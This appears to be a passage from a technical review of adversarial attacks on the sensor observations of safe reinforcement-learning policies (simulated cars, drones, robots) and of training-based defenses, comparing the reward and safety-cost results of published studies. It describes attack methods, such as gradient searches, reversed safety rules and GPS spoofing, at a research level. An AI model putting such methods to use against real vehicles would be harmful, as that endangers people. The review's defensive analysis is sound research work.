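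A developer could instead corrupt the recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues tried adding noise to the recorded observations or actions, and replacing some episodes with random behavior. In Drone-Circle, this reduced the safety cost under attack in 14 of 15 cases but made the recordings much less useful for teaching a policy to fly. It had little effect in Car-Circle, and in Drone-Run it multiplied the safety cost under attack by 2.4 to 25 at radii up to 0.10.

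The same attack works outside simulation, at least on an undefended policy. When Fan and colleagues ran it on their small camera-guided robot, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Without an attack, it stayed on the track in all 20. Fan and colleagues did not train a defended version.

### Attacks that reverse the safety rule

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) start from a written safety rule instead of recordings. They express the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the distance to every hazard always stays above this value". Each run then gets a score that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks the rule.

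Their attacker reverses the rule and trains a second policy to break it. In each state, that policy proposes a harmful action, and the attacker looks for a permitted observation that brings the target policy's action close to the proposed one. The false observation must also make progress toward the goal look at least as good as before. An attacker who knows how the environment responds to actions can calculate the harmful action without training a second policy.

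None of the policies that Jiang and colleagues attacked had adversarial training. The targets were ordinary PPO and SAC policies whose reward came from the written rule, and constrained policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CVPO and FOCOPS. The researchers propose training against their attacker as a defense but do not test it. Their results therefore show that the attack exists, but not whether ADV-PPOL would withstand it.

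The next table shows the share of PPO-Lagrangian episodes with a violation, at a radius of 0.10. In PointGoal, a simulated robot must reach a goal without touching any of three hazards. In this version of CarCircle, a car must circle without hitting the walls. "Substitute" means the attacker trained its own stand-in for the policy or critic.

| Attack | Access | PointGoal | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|---|
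| Reversed rule | policy and environment model | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Reversed rule | substitute | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| MC | substitute | 20.5% | 47.5% |
| MR | substitute | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| MAD | substitute | 9.8% | 8.4% |

The reversed-rule attack is strong when the attacker knows the policy and the environment. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, it caused fewer violations than an MC attack with a substitute critic in 31 of the 32 combinations of task, algorithm and radius. Jiang and colleagues stress that their attack beats three older ones even with limited access, but those either aim to lower the reward or ignore the direction of the change. For attackers with limited access in these tasks, MC would have been a harder test, and ADV-PPOL(MC) at least trains against a version of it.

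The percentages are also not comparable with average costs. An episode counts as one violation whether it contains one unsafe step or many, and episodes can last up to 10,000 steps. A constrained policy with a cost limit of 5 could have one violation in every episode and still satisfy its constraint.

One of their examples shows why a defense tuned to the Run and Circle tasks might fail elsewhere. In Cart-Pole, a controller must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a fallen pole loses reward as well as safety. An attacker that learned to lower the reward did the most damage in this task. At a radius of 0.03, it made the controller break the rule in every test, while the reversed-rule attack left 54% of runs safe. The minimum-reward attack looked harmless in the tests by Liu and colleagues because higher reward and higher cost go together in their tasks. Where reward and safety go together,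 a maximum-reward (MR) attacker might help the policy stay safe, and training against it would then teach the policy very little about avoiding danger.

### The same few tasks

All the results above for defended policies come from Run and Circle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, with a car, ball, drone or ant. Fan and colleagues reused policies that Liu and colleagues trained, so only Xu and colleagues ran a separate round of adversarial training.

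Both sets of training runs include Car-Run and Car-Circle, but their results agree only in Car-Run. Without an attack in Car-Circle, Liu and colleagues' MC-trained car had no violations, while Xu and colleagues' had an average cost of 3.70. Under MAD, the cost of Xu and colleagues' car rose to 5.38, compared with 0.38 for the undefended car. Adversarial training thus made this car less safe both in normal conditions and under a mild attack. The teams may have used different task settings, since their undefended cars earned very different rewards (447 and 175).

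The tasks also have unusually simple safety boundaries, which consist of straight lines and, in Run, a speed limit. A fixed margin protects against many attackers here, which probably explains why Car-Run policies resist every tested attack at the training radius. With moving obstacles, the dangerous direction keeps changing, so a policy trained against only one attacker may have no single margin that protects it.

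## How much reward do the defenses give up, and why?

When nobody attacks, ADV-PPOL policies earn 10% to 56% less reward than undefended ones, with an average loss of about 30% over the six tasks of Liu and colleagues. Some loss is unavoidable, because a policy that must stay safe under attack has to keep its distance from the safety boundary. This safety margin seems to explain most of the loss in Car-Run and Ant-Run. In the other four tasks, much of the loss probably comes from poor training.

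### Reward without an attack

The table shows average reward and cost per episode when the observations are true. The percentages compare each defended policy with the undefended one.

| Task | Reward: undefended | Reward: MC-trained | Reward: MR-trained | Cost: undefended | Cost: MC-trained | Cost: MR-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 (−10%) | 498 (−11%) | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
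| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 (−24%) | 226 (−35%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 (−12%) | 596 (−15%) | 1.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 (−40%) | 275 (−39%) | 1.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 (−56%) | 358 (−49%) | 4.55 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 (−35%) | 123 (−34%) | 4.47 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

MC and MR training reduced reward by about the same amount except with the drones, where MC training reduced it less in Run and MR training reduced it less in Circle.

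Xu and colleagues trained ADV-PPOL(MC) themselves and measured smaller reward losses of 6% in Car-Run, 11% in Ball-Run, 12% in Car-Circle and 31% in Ball-Circle. Their own method, TCRL, lost 7%, 9%, 8% and 17% in the same tasks.

Defended policies can earn more than undefended ones under attack. Under the MC attack in Drone-Circle, the undefended drone's reward drops to 153, while the MC-trained drone earns 394. Under the minimum-reward attack, the MC-trained ant earns 10% more than the undefended ant in Ant-Run and 27% more in Ant-Circle. In Drone-Run, however, the undefended drone earns more under this attack (265 versus 211).

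### The unused cost allowance

The cost limit allows an average of five violations per episode. Without an attack, nine of the twelve defended policies have none, and the highest average is 1.24. They stay this far below the limit because ADV-PPOL applies it to the cost under attack, so the policy has to leave room for the violations an attack causes.

Most of the defended policies do not use the full allowance under attack either. One reason may be that a small change in the target can take a policy from no violations to constant violations, as it does for the vehicle on a line. With a correction strength of 1 and a radius of 0.25, a target of 0.75 gives no violations under a steady attack, and a target of 0.76 gives a violation on every step. No target gives an average of five violations, so training has to produce a policy with none.

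A policy's unused cost allowance does not measure how much reward it is missing. In Drone-Circle, the noise-trained drone earned a reward of 729 with a cost of 1.2, slightly more reward than the undefended drone earned with a cost of 4.55. A low cost without attack therefore cannot explain why the MC-trained drone earned only 310. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for constrained policies, notes more generally that a policy already within its cost limit can often earn more reward and remain safe with a better strategy.

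Lowering the cost limit does not create a safety margin, so a developer cannot count on it to give the same protection with less loss of reward. Even with a limit of zero, the best target for the vehicle is 1, right at the boundary. The undefended drone in Drone-Run had no violations without an attack and 79 under the MC attack. Tighter limits also reduced the reward of PPO-Lagrangian policies in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that a policy solves from camera images.

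Moving the boundary would work better. If every step above 0.75 has a cost during training, the vehicle learns a target of 0.75 without any attacker. Liu and colleagues did not compare ADV-PPOL with policies trained this way. Such a comparison would show how much of the protection comes from the margin alone.

Whether the lost reward is worth paying also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an MC attacker strikes in a fraction p of the episodes in Car-Run. The undefended car's average cost is then

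0.16·(1 − p) + 184·p,

which stays within the limit of 5 as long as p is below about 2.6%. An operator who expects fewer attacks than that could satisfy the constraint with the undefended car and keep the extra reward. Each attacked episode would still have about 184 violations, which few operators would call safe.

### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the vehicle earns a reward equal to its position at each step. Without an attack, it can stay at the boundary and earn 1 per step. If it instead aims for 0.75, which keeps it safe at a radius of 0.25, it earns 0.75 per step when nobody attacks, 25% less.

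Under the MC or MR attack, the vehicle settles at 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, where it is still safe and earns the full reward again. If a similar margin explains the lost reward in the robot tasks, the defended policies should also regain most of that reward under attack. The table shows how much reward each defended policy loses without an attack and how much it regains under the attack used in its training.

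| Task | MC-trained: lost | MC-trained: regained | MR-trained: lost | MR-trained: regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 55 | 47 | 63 | 54 |
| Drone-Run | 83 | 9 | 120 | 16 |
| Ant-Run | 88 | 59 | 107 | 83 |
| Car-Circle | 177 | −7 | 172 | 6 |
| Drone-Circle | 397 | 84 | 349 | 6 |
| Ant-Circle | 65 | 3 | 64 | 6 |

Car-Run fits the vehicle example closely. The attack returns about 86% of the lost reward. In Ant-Run it returns 68% or 77%.

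In the remaining tasks, it returns at most 21%. The drone in Drone-Run flies well below the speed at which an attack would make it unsafe most of the time, or it flies badly for some other reason. The Circle results are harder to interpret because an attack there can also disrupt the circling and reduce the reward, so a small return in Circle doesn't prove that the margin was unnecessary.

### Necessary margin or poor training?

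Liu and colleagues' results with FOCOPS show that the loss of reward depends on the learning algorithm as well as the attack. In Car-Circle without an attack, the undefended car earned 304, the MC-trained car earned 269 (12% less), and the MR-trained car earned 306. In Car-Run, the reward fell from 509 to 473 with MC training (7%) and to 487 with MR training (4%).

The FOCOPS losses look small partly because the undefended FOCOPS car was already cautious, earning 32% less than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car in Car-Circle. It still far exceeded the cost limit under the MR attack, while the MR-trained car earned almost the same reward and stayed well within the limit. A policy that is cautious in the wrong places can therefore give up a lot of reward without gaining protection.

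In Car-Circle, the MR-trained FOCOPS car also earned more reward than both ADV-PPOL cars (306, compared with 270 and 275), and it met the cost limit under the MAD, MC and MR attacks. At least 31 points of ADV-PPOL(MR)'s 172-point loss in reward were therefore probably unnecessary.

Training on random noise alone reduced the reward by 25% in Ant-Circle and by 4% or less in the other five tasks. Because random noise requires a much smaller margin than the MC attack, much of the 35% reward reduction under MC training probably comes from the difficulty of learning to walk in a circle with unreliable observations.

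The size of the necessary margin also varies with the policy. In Car-Run, the smoothed policy SA-PPOL(MC) met the cost limit with almost no loss of reward, and the MC attack evidently sped it up less than it sped up the MC-trained car. A policy that reacts less to false observations needs a smaller margin, so it can drive closer to the speed limit.

The choice of constrained algorithm affects reward even when nobody perturbs the observations. *HASARD* compared six versions of PPO. The version with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier stayed close to the cost limit but often had the lowest reward. The version with PID control, which Liu and colleagues also used, consistently met the limit and most often outperformed the others.

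Without a cost limit, robustness need not reduce reward when there is no attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* for problems in which a false observation never changes which action is best. In these problems, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack. They argue that nearly all states in complex tasks meet this condition, though their theory assumes a finite set of actions, such as the buttons of a video game.

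False observations affect the vehicle only because it has a cost limit. Without the limit, its best action would be to move up as fast as possible from every position, whatever it observed. With the limit, its best action is to move by exactly 1 − y, where y is its true position. Any error in the observation then leads to a wrong action, and only a margin can protect the vehicle.

### Weaker attackers during training

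Gradually increasing the radius, as ADV-PPOL does, can prevent only extra reward losses, such as those of a drone that never learns to fly fast. The necessary margin remains because the policy must still withstand the full radius at the end of training.

Other methods limit the attacker throughout training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, trained controllers against an attacker that pushes on a simulated pendulum. They observe that an unrestrained attacker often ruins normal performance, so their attacker maximizes the ratio

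(total cost) / (total squared size of the disturbance).

Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so it benefits the attacker only if the cost rises more than fourfold. On a double pendulum, the proposed controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one outside the training range. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum.

"Cost" in their work means poor control performance, and there is no separate safety limit. The method would need changes to handle safety violations because it uses the logarithm of the total cost, which must be above zero, and a well-trained constrained policy may have no violations. In a driving task, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) instead gives the attacker a limited budget so that attacks do not dominate training.

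### Reward-preserving attacks

An attack radius that is harmless in one situation can make the task impossible in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from large observation errors on open ground, but the same errors make crossing the bridge nearly impossible, and it learns nothing useful from repeated failure. Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the attack's strength to the situation.

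They call an attack α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack can still earn at least

Q_worst + α·(Q_normal − Q_worst).

Q_normal is the best possible future reward without an attack, and Q_worst is the best possible under the strongest allowed attack. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, a future reward of at least 68 must still be possible under the attack. The limit on the attack loosens as α falls, from allowing no loss of reward at α = 1 to allowing the attack's full strength at α = 0.

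Nobody can compute these optimal values for a large task, so the algorithm estimates them with critics and a reference policy, which is a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the direction in which a small change to the observation would most reduce the reward critic's prediction. This is the opposite of the MR attacker's search.
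2. A second critic predicts the future reward for 40 attack strengths. They start at 0.3, and each is three quarters of the one before.
3. The algorithm selects the greatest strength at which the predicted reward is still above the threshold. It calculates the threshold from the predictions for no attack and for a constant attack at 0.3.
4. It draws the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution. The draw has a 99% chance of falling below the selected strength, and the algorithm caps it at 0.5.

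The random draw exposes the critic to many strengths. Most draws are weak, and the average draw is only about 22% of the selected strength, because an exponential distribution with 1% of its probability above x has a mean of x/ln(100). The occasional draw above 0.3 puts the policy in very hard situations, which improved the results.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with policies trained by SAC. They trained a policy for 20 million steps without attacks and then for 30 million more with attacks, using three random seeds per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good reward over the whole range of test strengths, and 0.6 worked best.

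Policies trained at one constant strength did well at that strength but worse at others. Policies trained at uniformly random strengths resisted a wider range of attacks. The policy with α = 0.6 earned more than those policies both with and without an attack. In tests with two other kinds of attack, policies trained for a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

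All these tests measured only reward. Schott and colleagues did not combine the method with a cost limit. Three of its features could cause problems for a constrained policy.

First, the threshold restrains only attacks that lower reward. An MR attacker raises the reward by making the car speed, so the estimated reward would stay above the threshold at every attack strength, and the rule would never weaken the attack. A constrained version would have to count only the reward a policy can earn within its cost limit.

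Because most draws are weak and harmful ones are rare, a policy could also meet its cost limit in training but still be unsafe against an attacker who uses full strength at every step. Training on random noise has the same problem.

Preserving reward can also discourage the policy from choosing a safer route. Schott and colleagues show that the best choice changes under such an attack only if the safer option improves the worst case by more than about α/(1 − α) times the reward it gives up in normal conditions. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a detour that gives up 10 points of reward has to improve the worst case by more than 15. That trade-off is reasonable when only reward matters, but a cost limit is supposed to hold however much reward is lost.

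### Comparing defenses fairly

Researchers usually call a constrained policy safe if its average cost stays within the limit, and they also report its reward. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows this rule with a limit of 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. Comparisons of defenses should use the cost under the most damaging attack tested. Liu and colleagues instead highlight the two policies with the lowest cost under each attacker and use reward only to break ties. This favors very cautious policies even when others also meet the limit.

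In Car-Run, the two rules give different winners. The table lists the policies by their reward without an attack and shows the highest average cost that any of the five attackers (random, MAD, Adaptive MAD, MC and MR) caused for each policy.

| Policy | Reward without attack | Highest cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 184.1 |
| Noise-trained | 557 | 183.9 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 552 | 3.3 |
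| SA-PPOL(MR) | 549 | 25.7 |
| SA-PPOL | 534 | 13.8 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 506 | 0.02 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 498 | 0.04 |

ADV-PPOL(MC) has the lowest cost, but SA-PPOL(MC) earns the most reward among the policies that meet the cost limit. On the other five tasks, however, SA-PPOL(MC) is either unsafe under the MC attack or nearly useless.

A stricter comparison would measure reward at equal cost under attack. Liu and colleagues trained each defense at a single cost limit and radius per task, so the resulting policies have different costs. Randomly mixing two policies can make the costs equal. If an operator uses the undefended car policy in 1.8% of episodes and ADV-PPOL(MC) in the rest, the average cost under the MC attack rises to 3.3, the same as for SA-PPOL(MC). Without an attack, the mixture earns a reward of about 507, compared with 552 for SA-PPOL(MC). Nobody would want to deploy such a mixture,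 but the calculation shows that the lower cost of ADV-PPOL(MC) does not make up for its lower reward in this comparison. Training every defense at several cost limits would give a more useful answer.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark based on industrial planning problems, first removes every algorithm that another one beats on both reward and violations. It then ranks the rest by a weighted score of reward and violations, each scaled to a common range. In the table, the first step leaves the undefended and noise-trained policies, as well as SA-PPOL(MC) and ADV-PPOL(MC).

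Scaling reward and cost can hide serious violations, as *SafeOR-Gym* acknowledges. If SA-PPOL(MC) were not in the table and a developer scaled reward and cost to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted cost from reward, SA-PPOL(MR) would score 0.67 and ADV-PPOL(MC) 0.13, although SA-PPOL(MR) exceeds the cost limit fivefold. Checking each policy against the limit before calculating any score avoids this.

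Comparing defenses by cost alone can favor policies that do very little, because a robot that stands still is usually safe. Liu and colleagues exclude such policies with a cutoff of 30% of the undefended policy's reward. This cutoff is arbitrary, and the result can depend on it. ADV-PPOL(MC) keeps 44% of that reward in Drone-Circle, so a 50% cutoff would exclude it too.

The cost limit can make a comparison uninformative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same limit of 20 to six tasks, and in two of them every method's reward fell to near zero, so the methods could not be told apart. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 5 for every task, although their episodes last from 100 to 300 steps. The limit therefore allows violations in 5% of steps in Drone-Run but only 1.7% in Drone-Circle, which may partly explain the larger loss of reward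 in Drone-Circle.

Total cost can also mislead when a robot crashes early. For attacks that change episode length, Fan and colleagues therefore also report violations per step and the share of episodes that end early.

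## What happens when the defenses are applied to vehicles?

Training against false observations usually reduces collisions for simulated cars and drones, at least under the attacks used in training. But most of this work includes safety in the reward or limits something other than a safety cost. Only one vehicle study combines the maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attackers with a cost constraint, and it found that training on random noise worked about as well as training against either attacker. Nobody seems to have tested a defended constrained policy against false observations on a physical vehicle or robot.

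### Saving fuel in a hybrid car

In a hybrid car, a controller decides how much power the combustion engine provides, and the battery supplies or absorbs the difference. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, used the methods of Liu and colleagues to train such a controller for a simulated Toyota hybrid. The car follows a standard European fuel-test speed schedule that covers 10.93 km. The controller observes the battery's charge and the car's speed, and its reward is the negative of the fuel burned, in grams.

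The cost depends on how far the charge lies outside an allowed range:

cost = max(charge − upper limit, 0) + max(lower limit − charge, 0)

Both limits on the battery's charge start at the same balance point, spread apart early in the trip and return to it at the end. The car therefore has to finish with the charge it started with. Without this rule, the controller could save fuel by draining the battery, so low fuel use means little unless the safety cost is also low.

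Yan works at the carmaker BYD and Sun at Tsinghua University, so this is a later use of the attackers by a separate team. The team is not fully independent, because they thank Zuxin Liu, the original work's lead author, for advice.

Yan and Sun trained seven policies: an undefended one, one trained on random noise, ADV-PPOL(MC), ADV-PPOL(MR), and the three versions of the smoothing defense SA-PPOL. They tested each one without an attack and under the random, MAD, Adaptive MAD, MC and MR attackers, with a radius of 0.015. They judged that every policy except SA-PPOL(MR) solved the problem. SA-PPOL(MR) also failed in three of the six locomotion tasks. Yan and Sun want the cost to be close to zero but state no numerical limit, so this standard is looser than the limit of 5 in the locomotion tests.

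The noise-trained vehicle controller did about as well as the MC-trained and MR-trained ones, whereas noise-trained robots in the locomotion tasks exceeded the cost limit in eleven of twelve cases under MC and MR attacks. The SA-PPOL vehicle policies also had higher costs than the others even without an attack, whereas standard SA-PPOL always met the limit in the unattacked locomotion tasks.

The shape of the constraint may explain both differences. Suppose the charge reading is 0.015 too high for the whole trip. A controller that brings the reading back to the balance point leaves the battery 0.015 too low. Aiming 0.015 higher would correct this, but if the reading were 0.015 too low instead, the battery would finish 0.03 too full. No safety margin protects against both errors, so a policy has less to learn from MC and MR training than in Car-Run, where driving more slowly is always safer.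 The cost also grows gradually with the error instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a boundary. SA-PPOL's smoothing weakens the controller's response to small differences in charge, and the controller probably needs that response to finish at an exact value.

### Attacks at a few critical moments

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* trains a driving policy, called CARRL, against an attacker that falsifies the policy's observations. In the traffic simulator SUMO, a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic within 30 time steps. It observes 26 numbers that describe its own motion and the six nearest vehicles, and it controls its acceleration. The attacker may falsify the observation in at most five steps, so it has to choose when to act.

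The attacker is a trained policy. At each step it receives the true observation, its remaining budget and the action the driver would take without an attack. It decides whether to attack now and, if so, which acceleration to try to induce in the driver. A 50-step gradient search then looks for a false observation within the ε-ball that brings the driver's action as close as possible to that target. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it learns to save its budget for moments when a wrong acceleration leads to a crash. Training ignores the attacker's choice of acceleration in steps without an attack, because it has no effect there.

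The driver learns with SAC, which reuses old experience. Because few steps are under attack, the algorithm stores attacked and clean steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. The attacker and the driver take turns training, so the driver keeps facing new attacks.

CARRL's constraint applies only to the attacked steps:

average D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)) ≤ 0.1

A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit, which applies to the change in the policy, not to a safety cost. Collisions affect only the reward, which is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if the car collides, so nothing requires the collision rate to stay below a set level. CARRL is therefore closer to adversarial training combined with the SA-PPO penalty than to ADV-PPOL.

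The table gives the percentage of episodes that end in a collision. SAC-Lagrangian has a safety constraint but no defense against false observations, and DARRL is an earlier defense that trains against attacks at every step.

| Radius | PPO | SAC-Lagrangian | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
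| 0.07 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 38.7 |

CARRL had the fewest collisions at every radius, and its results barely varied between training runs. But the comparison favors CARRL, because the other methods had not been trained against sparse attacks. CARRL's protection also weakens abruptly between radii of 0.05 and 0.07, as it would if the policy relied on a limited safety margin.

Without an attack, CARRL drove at 10.98 meters per second on average, 15% slower than PPO. The published results include speeds but not total rewards, and CARRL may have lost proportionally less reward than speed. A slower car receives less reward per step but takes more steps to complete the turn. Apart from discounting, the speed rewards over a completed turn of fixed length add up to nearly the same total at any speed, so the policy had little incentive to drive faster.

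In another test, the attacker could act at every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a version trained against constant attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. These figures are probably percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons. Both rates can fall because a car that waits too long neither crashes nor finishes the turn.

### A limit on collision risk

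Among these driving studies, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a safety cost limit. It trains a policy called IGCARL for the same left turn. The work comes from an overlapping group of authors at Beijing Jiaotong University, but not the team behind the recording-based attack. Its attacker also earns reward only for collisions, but it can act at every step and learns to plan several steps ahead.

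IGCARL has two constraints. One limits the squared difference between the driver's actions on true and false observations. The other limits collision risk, which the attacker's critic estimates. Because that critic predicts collisions under a continuing attack, it resembles the worst-case cost critic in TCRL.

However, the risk limit is weaker than it looks. It applies to the action the driver would take on the true observation, not the action it takes under attack. The algorithm also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which can understate the danger. These estimates include a bonus for randomness in the attacker's behavior, so the threshold of 0.01 does not correspond to a 1% chance of a collision.

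The next table again shows the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Radius | SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 64.6 | 83.3 | 42.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.05 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 12.8 |

IGCARL did best at the two larger radii, but the other three policies had fewer collisions at 0.01. Without an attack, IGCARL was only 4% slower than SAC-Lagrangian. It crashed less often at 0.05 than at 0.03, which should be impossible for a single policy under an ideal attacker, since every false observation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. The team may have trained a separate policy for each radius, or the attack may have missed harmful observations at 0.05.

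DARRL's collision rate without an attack was 1.5% here and 18.3% in the CARRL tests, although the task was nominally the same. The reported differences between these methods therefore depend partly on how well each team trained the competing policies.

Fan, Wei and colleagues also measured how much small perturbations changed each policy's actions. As in the locomotion tasks, stable actions were not enough to make a policy safe. Among the competing methods, the algorithm TD3 produced the most stable actions, but its car crashed in 76.5% of episodes under attack at a radius of 0.05.

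### Drones with faulty sensors

Attacks on drones can falsify one sensor for many seconds. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) simulates such attacks on five sensors of a quadrotor. GPS readings drift by 1 to 20 meters for up to a minute, and gyroscope readings oscillate by 1 to 90 degrees. The paper compares its method, also called ARMOR, with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a second learner.

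In the main comparison, RARL completed 78% to 92% of missions without a crash, depending on the sensor. It failed when the attack moved to a sensor that had been reliable throughout training:

| Sensor attacked in training | Sensor attacked in test | RARL: success / crashes | ARMOR: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |

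ARMOR gives the policy a summary of the drone's state instead of the raw readings. During training, one network produces this summary with full knowledge of the attack, including which sensor is affected, how large the error is and how long it lasts. A second network learns to produce the same summary from only the last 200 time steps of readings, and it replaces the first in flight. The policies of Liu and colleagues act only on the current observation, but a history of readings can reveal an error that a single observation would not, because a false position may not fit the drone's recent movement.

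Slow GPS drift was harder for both methods. RARL completed 63% of missions and crashed in 18%, while ARMOR completed 81% with no crashes. Neither method has a cost limit, so unsafe movements only lower the reward. Dash and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained delivery drones to keep their distance from each other by adjusting their speed. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position, so bad GPS corrupts what every drone observes about its neighbors. In their simulations, collisions stayed near zero when up to 35% of observations were false, and these drones did better than drones trained without attacks. Here, too, the penalty for flying too close is part of the reward.

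Their attacker needs no search. It shifts each number in the observation by its full allowed amount, in the direction that lowers the critic's value:

s̃ = s − κ·sign(∇V(s))

In this formula, κ sets a separate error limit for each number. The attack takes little computation. However, V rates the false situation as if it were real, while the MC attacker rates the action that the false observation causes in the true state. The formula may therefore make neighboring drones look dangerously close, which could prompt caution. A spoofer who wanted a collision would more likely make them look farther apart.

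Some evidence suggests that training a drone on artificial perturbations prepares it for realistic spoofing. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains a drone on gradient-based perturbations and then tests it, in simulation, against GPS spoofing that distorts where obstacles appear to be. The trained drone kept a smoother altitude and steadier clearance from obstacles than the alternatives. However, the attack was fairly mild, since the drones could still reach their destinations.

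### Tests on physical robots

Each hardware experiment covers only part of the problem. Fan and colleagues tested a constrained policy with no defense on a wheeled robot. At a perturbation radius of 0.2, an attack with access to the policy's gradients drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, while random perturbations of the same size never did.

*Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots against an attacker that can falsify their perception of the terrain, and it runs the resulting policies on a real robot. The training aims to keep the robot moving and does not limit a separate safety cost.

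*MAGICS* (2024) tests an adversarially trained safety policy on a real four-legged robot, but the attacker pulls on the robot instead of changing its observations. The policy was trained with forces of up to 50 newtons and, on the real robot, withstood 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 newtons. This suggests that adversarial training can carry over from simulation to hardware and to stronger disturbances. However, a robot being pulled can still sense its true posture and correct it, whereas a robot with false observations may correct in the wrong direction.

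### How well does the ε-ball describe sensor error?

The ε-ball suits small errors that stay within a known range, such as errors in estimating battery charge. Cars cannot measure charge directly, so they estimate it from voltage, current and internal resistance. Yan and Sun regard random noise as the attack closest to present driving conditions, but they also list temperature among the causes of error. Because temperature changes slowly, an estimate can be slightly wrong in the same direction for a whole trip. A persistent MC attack may represent such an error better than random noise does.

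Using a single radius for every number is harder to justify. If charge runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.015 allows an error of 1.5% of a full battery, but it allows an error of only 0.05 km/h in a speed measured in meters per second, unless the developer rescales the speed first. GPS errors between tall buildings reach 10 to 60 meters, according to Zongo and colleagues. They therefore set a separate limit for each number and base the position limits on measured errors.

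Even with separate limits, the ball allows combinations of errors that no real fault would produce. If GPS places a drone too far east, its distance to the destination changes to match, but an attacker within the ball can change the two independently. Training against impossible combinations may make a policy more cautious than it needs to be. A similar problem arises with the wheeled robot of Fan and colleagues, whose attack changed 128 numbers that a network had extracted from the camera image. They did not try to produce these changes by altering what the camera saw, and a radius of 0.1 in those numbers has no obvious physical meaning.

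Some of the most dangerous observation errors lie far outside any small perturbation ball. If the car in the left-turn task fails to detect an oncoming vehicle, the recorded distance and speed of the nearest traffic can change completely in one step. A ball large enough to include that error would also let the attacker hide or invent traffic at every step, so the safest policy might be never to turn.
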